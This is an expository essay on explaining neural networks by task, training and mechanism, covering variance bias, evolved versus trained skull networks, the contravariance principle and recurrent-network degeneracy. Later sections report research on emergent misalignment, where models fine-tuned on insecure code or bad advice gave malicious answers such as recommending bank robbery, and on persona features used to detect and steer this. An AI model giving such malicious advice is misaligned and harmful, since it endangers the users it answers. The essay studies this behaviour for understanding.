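### Easy and hard features

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that received a list of binary values and answered two yes-or-no questions about it. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one depended on a complicated combination of them. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs.

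In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard feature only about 5%, although the network computed both answers from that layer in the same way, through weighted sums. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

Suppose a layer contains the quantities 3e and g, where e and g are the answers to the two questions, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The signs of these quantities give both answers without error. Their variances are 9 and 1, so e accounts for 90% of the total. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, would find e first. A researcher who stopped there would miss g, which is half of what the network computes.

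Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. When networks were compared by which inputs they encode similarly, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained only on the easy one and differed greatly from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features even resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones.

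Learning order is part of the cause. Networks usually learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to account for more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, even though the final task was the same.

The rest comes mostly from the number of ways to represent a hard feature. As a simple example, the table shows two pairs of units that could compute XOR (either input but not both).

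| Inputs a, b | "a without b", "b without a" | "a or b", "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Adding the two numbers in the middle column gives XOR, and so does subtracting the second number from the first in the right-hand column. But the middle pair is the same for inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, and the right-hand pair is the same for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so neither pair can be worked out from the other. A network that mixes such methods spreads the feature over directions that don't vary together.

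How hard a feature is depends on the task, so the task is part of the explanation. But the task alone does not determine the gap in variance between easy and hard features, because changing the training order changes the gap even when the task stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues also report that features take up more variance when they are more common in the training data, and that transformers and convolutional networks have similar biases.

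Interventions can confirm that a feature affects the output, but they help only partly, because researchers usually choose which features to test with the same variance-based methods. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then finding out which internal features each part of that behaviour depends on. In the two-feature network, changing the strong direction would not affect the answers to the hard question, so a researcher would know that something was missing. Such a gap is much harder to notice with a language model, because nobody can list everything it does.

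### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting one unit's activation at every pixel shows exactly what that unit does. The networks have no unseen inputs on which their outputs might differ.

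One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The program then varied the networks that drew the chosen pictures by changing weights and adding units. The site set no target picture. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it in the conventional way to copy the skull, which it did almost exactly.

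In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the units formed a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the picture matched only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

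Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently when one weight changes. Suppose the brightness at horizontal position x should be |x|. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Another adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with a weight of 1. Both give the same output for every x. If we change one of these weights from 1 to 2 in each network, the first outputs 2|x|, which is still symmetrical, while the second doubles the brightness on one side only.

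Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents one regularity separately in several places, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. To check whether the copy would look tidier in different coordinates, as when an alignment map separates two mixed quantities, they tried another set of coordinates and also changed the weights in random directions. They found similar disorder in both cases.

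This is strong evidence that a network can produce correct output without tidy organisation, but weaker evidence about which training methods produce the disorder. The evolved network's weights and architecture developed together as people selected the variants they preferred, whereas the copy had to use an architecture that had developed with different weights. Kumar and colleagues examined only three pictures in depth, and they don't claim that conventional training must have this result.

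Their evidence about language models is weaker. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 instead of 9 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It might have used separate methods for stationery and poultry, but a single method that some wordings disrupt could produce the same mistake.

### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

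Drawing one picture is a small task, and a more demanding task might leave less room for such differences. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue for this view in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) and call it the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The harder task therefore has at most as many solutions as the easier one.

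A great many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 kinds. If nearly every mechanism that can do a task has a particular feature, the demands of the task explain why a successful network has it. If many different mechanisms would work, the one we find is largely an accident of the network's history.

Cao and Yamins support this with results from neuroscience. Networks trained only to label photographs predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain better than earlier models and various controls. The networks had learned nothing about neurons, so Cao and Yamins think the match would be a very unlikely coincidence unless the task had led brains and networks to similar solutions. They don't claim that a task has only one solution, and they accept that some features of a brain may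 come from its development or ancestry, and that two solutions may differ in ways that don't affect how they work.

The principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions is a tautology, as its proponents say. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out that whether the remaining solutions resemble one another is a separate question. Suppose five solutions lie at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, with less similar solutions farther apart. The average distance between two of them is 2. If a harder task rules out the middle three, the remaining two are 4 apart, so there are fewer solutions but they are less alike.

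### Recurrent networks on harder tasks

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, differed greatly after learning the same task from different starting weights. Huang, Singh and colleagues later tested the contravariance principle directly in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) by training 3,400 recurrent networks on four kinds of task.

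In one task, each channel occasionally receives a 1 or a −1, and the network has to keep outputting the most recent value for each channel. The network needs two stable states for one channel and eight for three. The three-channel version is harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, because a network that can handle three channels can also handle one.

The researchers trained 50 networks for each condition until they reached similar losses. They compared how the networks' activity developed over time, and they compared weights by

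d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P reorders the units of the second network, so that a mere difference in numbering doesn't count. They also measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials or delays twice as long as in training.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| More reshaping of internal features during training | more alike | less alike | less alike |
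| Wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

If we treat the pattern of activity over time as a guide to the algorithm, a harder task explains more of a network's algorithm and less of its particular weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks push weights further from their random starting values, so the weights of different networks end up further apart. However, a measure that compared activations but ignored how they change over time did not show the same trend.

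The bottom two rows of the table show that changing the width or adding a penalty made the networks more alike even though the task was the same, so difficulty is not the only cause of agreement. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks for solutions that ordinary training tends to miss. If training favours simple solutions, a hundred networks may agree because of how they were trained, even though the task allowed other solutions.

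Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn part of the principle into theorems. They measure difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear effect a network needs in order to do the task. Suppose that weighted sums of one network's values reproduce the other's in two neighbouring layers. Then, in the earlier layer,

share of units that match one for one ≥ m/d

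where d is the number of units in the layer. If the task requires at least 60 of 100 units, at least 60% will match. The reason is that max(0, z) has a kink at z = 0, which a weighted sum cannot smooth away. If the kinks were in different places in the two networks, the next layers would not match.

They also prove that agreement at the last layer normally extends to earlier layers, provided the networks are minimal, which roughly means they have no redundant units. The two skull networks agree at the last layer and very little before it. The theorem doesn't apply to them because the trained copy contained far more distinct patterns than it needed, so conventional training can produce networks that the theorem doesn't cover. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use much of their capacity, since adding more keeps lowering their loss, but they leave measuring this to future work.

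Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on hard features looked less alike. This does not necessarily conflict with the principle, because "hard" has a different meaning in their work. A network that computes their hard feature may be unable to compute the easy one. Yamins and Nayebi also show that the kind of comparison Lampinen and colleagues used can make networks with matching units look different, for example when one network contains more copies of some units.

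### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Even if a task tightly constrained how a network handles the task's own inputs, it would not directly constrain how the network handles other inputs. Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behaviour on inputs very different from those examples.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material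 for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. The model became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in any of these subjects, but not after training on the corresponding good advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

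Safety training does not seem to be necessary for the effect, because a version of GPT-4o without it became misaligned to a similar degree. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. In one test, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all of the misalignment.

The effect does not appear in every model, and its form varies. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the training data was ordinary conversations, only one of six fine-tuned models became clearly misaligned, with a rate of 18%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment differed widely in the kind of misbehaviour, such as deception,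 discrimination or dangerous advice.

The narrow task consists of programming requests and a norm that counts insecure code as correct. A model that writes insecure code does this task perfectly whether it is otherwise unchanged or also recommends bank robbery when asked about money. The task cannot explain why training produced one of these models rather than the other, because its norm doesn't apply to questions about money.

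### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of character the model imitates. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, including cruel and dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model imitate such characters more, because doing so makes those answers more probable, and that these characters also behave badly on other subjects.

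We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule and some invented numbers. Suppose the model initially gives a malicious character a probability of 1% and a helpful one 99%. In reply to an ordinary request, the malicious character writes insecure code 90% of the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious character is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

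If a teacher asks for flawed code for a course, the helpful character also writes it 90% of the time, and the probability stays at 1%. The code is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the model already associates with each situation.

Nadaf tested a version of this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf found directions in the activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

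The first result is less convincing than the second, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour and may simply have prevented it from learning much from the bad examples. The model also did not reproduce the effect of an educational setting. The rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same kind of code in an educational setting. The contrast found in GPT-4o may therefore depend on the model.

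Other evidence also points to the model's state before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. They also varied the training schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features to web documents with recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did.

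Emergent misalignment has several rival explanations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training, although this fits poorly with the result for the version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the spread would be surprising if we judged similarity between subjects by the model's own representations. Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

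### Explaining a network by its training

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested in 2019 that a network is often easier to understand through the process that produced it than through its weights. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than a hundred lines of code, while the trained network has millions of weights. They proposed explaining a network by its objective, its architecture and its learning rule. Cao and Yamins use the same three factors and compare them to an organism's need to survive, its anatomy, and evolution and learning.

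How a network developed explains some features that its task does not. The order in which a network learns features explains much of why an easy feature takes up more variance than a hard one. The two skull networks differ internally because one developed through many small variations and the other learned to copy a finished picture.

An explanation of emergent misalignment must also include the training data and the starting weights. The models trained on secure and insecure code had the same architecture, learning rule and form of loss function, and differed only in their training examples. The starting weights matter because they contain what the model had already learned about villains and bad advice.

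As Davies and Khakzar argued, we cannot work out what a finished network computes from an account of how it learned. In each condition of their study, Huang and colleagues trained 50 recurrent networks with the same procedure, and the networks still differed. A researcher would have to run or examine one of these networks to find out what it would do on a longer trial.

### Looking for organised parts

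Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation look inside the network instead. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining a system piecemeal does not show how it works as a whole. They recommend that researchers coordinate several methods to uncover its functional organisation, as biologists do with organisms. Marcin Rabiza divides the work into taking the network apart, finding out what each component does, and putting the results together. The components may be single units, circuits or patterns of activation.

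OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment follows much of this pattern. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning. They then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

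The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. The researchers would not have known which internal state to monitor from the narrow task or a description of the training.

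In Rumana's terms, a mechanistic explanation describes how success comes about, and the same method works for failure. It cannot determine whether a result is a success or a failure, because that depends on a norm. It also does not explain why the feature was there to be strengthened, because that explanation requires the history of training.

A search for mechanisms also has to start from some behaviour. Wang and colleagues already knew about the misaligned answers and had 44 questions that elicited them. They found that the most relevant features also stood out when they compared activations on the training examples alone, but they still needed the questions to test what those features do.

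Finally, a network may not have parts that are simpler to describe than the whole. A researcher can point to the units for the mouth in the evolved skull network, but in the trained copy would mostly find irregular patches that no one would recognise as part of a skull. An accurate list of these patches might be no shorter than the list of weights.
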